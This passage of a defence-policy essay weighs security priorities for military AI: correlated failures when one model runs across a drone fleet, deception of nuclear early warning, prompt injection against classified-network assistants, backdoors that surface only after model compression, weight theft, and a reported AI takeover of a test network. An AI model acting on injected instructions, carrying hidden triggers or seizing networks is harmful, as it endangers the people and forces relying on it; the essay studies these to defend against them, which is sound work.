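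For the seeker, the important network is the laboratory's, which holds the weights, training images and signing key. The table's network risk of 0.02 covers only the drone, so it understates the value of securing the laboratory. In the tests of roof decals, attackers without access to the target model lost roughly half their advantage. Bastian, who runs SABER, told DARPA that researchers haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine different kinds of attack.

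The calculation also treats every compromise as equally bad. A stolen password that nobody uses counts as much as a missile that hits the wrong road. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes that testers look for violations of what a system is supposed to do, not only for computers they can take over. It adds that an attacker who succeeds against a model hasn't always penetrated the larger system. For a seeker, testers could count missed launchers and strikes on the wrong object, whatever the cause, and weight each by the harm it does.

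### One model across a whole fleet

The most serious omission is that the calculation covers one system at a time, whereas an armed force may put the same model on thousands of drones. Suppose ten drones attack a launcher whose disguise has a 30 percent chance of deceiving each one. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). But if the drones carry the same model and approach in similar conditions, a disguise that deceives one will probably deceive the rest, so the chance that all ten fail is close to 30 percent. An average of three drones fail in both cases, so a test that reports only the average failure rate will not reveal the difference.

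A poisoned update, a stolen signing key or a flaw in a shared library can make many units lose the same ability at once, possibly in the middle of a battle. This is probably the main way an attack on military AI could become a catastrophe. Saltini warns of cascading failures in highly networked forces. In an extreme case, she writes, the damage to conventional deterrence might pressure a state into considering a limited nuclear response.

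Using different models reduces the danger, but by less than it would if their failures were independent. Suppose half the drones carry a second model that also fails 30 percent of the time. Both models would fail in 9 percent of attacks if their failures were independent, but in 18 percent if a disguise that works on one model works on the other 60 percent of the time. Hoffman notes that models trained in different ways may still learn the same misleading patterns, and suggests that models using different kinds of data may be more robust than models that all use the same data. A second model also needs its own tests. A small army might do better with a simple check that doesn't use machine learning, such as rejecting any object identified as a truck that is far too large to be one.

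Saltini recommends keeping the ability to return to manual control, which requires people to have enough time and practice. If each person in a 20-person targeting cell spends five minutes per target, the cell can handle 240 targets an hour, about a quarter of the 1,000 recommendations that Maven can produce. A realistic fallback plan therefore has to specify which work will stop. According to Defense One, *PLA Daily* warned in April 2025 that commanders can become dependent on technology, and recommended war games in which they practise overruling bad advice from AI. Singer and Graham want every major American exercise to include real and fake targets.

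Limiting an AI system's authority is often the cheapest remedy. A commander can confine a weapon to a certain area and period, allow a command system to recommend targets but not approve them, or install a new model on a tenth of the fleet before the rest. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce these limits so that a deceived model can't remove them. These limits reduce the system's military value, since a drone confined to a small area can't follow a launcher that drives out of it.

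### Early warning and nuclear command

Saltini argues that states should keep AI out of the critical functions of nuclear command. Doing so would not remove the risk, because conventional surveillance systems that use AI may still supply information to nuclear commanders. If an enemy deceives those systems, leaders might wrongly believe that an attack is imminent.

China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes a similar debate in China. Some experts expect AI to sort early-warning data quickly and help separate false alarms from real ones, which would give leaders more time. Others fear that an adversary could deceive a model or poison it by choosing what to reveal and hide. Good training data is also scarce in the nuclear field.

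Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a person who acts on false warnings from a model has only limited control. The US Defense Department believes that China is building sensors that would let it retaliate before an incoming weapon explodes. That would leave very little time for manual checks, so leaders would need a source of warning that does not depend on the same model. Chinese analysts concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks likewise recommend more redundancy in information networks.

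### A sensor-guided weapon

The owner of a drone seeker should first limit where, when and what the drone may strike, because these limits reduce the harm from disguises, backdoors and ordinary errors. The next step is a field trial against cheap deception. A crew should try hard to fool the seeker with nets, mud, dummies and heated decoys while the drone films from the heights and angles it would use in an attack. The results would show which images to add to the training data and whether a second sensor helps enough to justify its weight. Trials with optimised patterns can come later, because printed patterns have so far had mixed results in the field.

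Developers should encrypt the weights from the start, because an enemy will probably recover a drone eventually. They should secure the laboratory while the field trials are under way, because one theft or one altered release could affect the whole fleet.

Testers also need to check the exact model file the drone will run. Developers often compress a model for a small computer by storing its weights less precisely. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this compression activated hidden behaviour. A scan of the original model might therefore miss a backdoor that works on the drone.

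Adversarial training comes later because it reduces accuracy. A weapon's owner should expect attacks, but still needs trial results to judge whether greater resistance to them is worth the additional errors. Hoffman notes that autonomous weapons face opponents in separate engagements, while attackers can probe a computer network constantly. The gaps between engagements give the owner time to retrain the model, although in Ukraine they may last only a few months.

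### A language model on a classified network

A classified network should already have strong identity checks, logs and separation from the internet. If it doesn't, the owner should fix that first. Otherwise, the first task is to restrict what the model can do. An assistant needs its own account with narrow permissions, and it should lose access to search and messaging tools before it processes a document from outside. Both controls are conventional, but the reason for them is specific to language models. Smith and Ingram go further and recommend limiting all automation in systems built around agents.

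The next priority is to keep full records of what the model received, wrote and did, so that investigators can trace an injected instruction to its source. The owner should then have a red team attack the complete assistant while it is connected to its real tools, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Microsoft's red team points out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product. After red teaming, filters are worth adding to stop careless attackers. Backdoor scanning can wait, because current scanners are poor at finding hidden behaviour that doesn't produce a fixed response.

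The order of safeguards depends on the assistant's job. If it has no tools and processes only documents written inside the unit, an outsider has few ways to plant an instruction. Stolen accounts and disloyal staff are then the greater danger, and conventional cyber defence should get most of the money. Whatever the job, a unit that can't do without the assistant should keep a second model or a manual procedure ready.

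### A frontier model held by a contractor

A contractor that holds one of the most capable models should make preventing theft its first priority, since nobody can recall stolen weights. Most of this protection comes from conventional and physical security. The contractor should reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights, guard the signing key separately, and staff its monitoring team around the clock. An AI model has already taken over a hardened test network at a median cost of $168, so defenders who wait until the next morning to respond may be too late. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) describes malware that gets new code from Google's Gemini model during an attack.

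Software suppliers need attention at the same time. Smith and Ingram recount how, in late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to Python's public software index. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch's test versions, and the installer gave priority to the public copy. The package sent users' names, settings and files to the attackers. A contractor can prevent this by installing software only from its own store of approved packages.

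Work that takes years should start now, especially on isolated facilities and chips that protect model weights in memory. Records of the training data are also urgent, because a backdoor in a frontier model could reach every customer at once, and removing it might mean repeating a training run that cost many millions of dollars. Monitoring for distillation comes next if the contractor also sells public access to the model. Tests against disguised vehicles or hostile documents can mostly wait until a customer has chosen how to use the model, because the results depend on which sensors and tools the customer connects.
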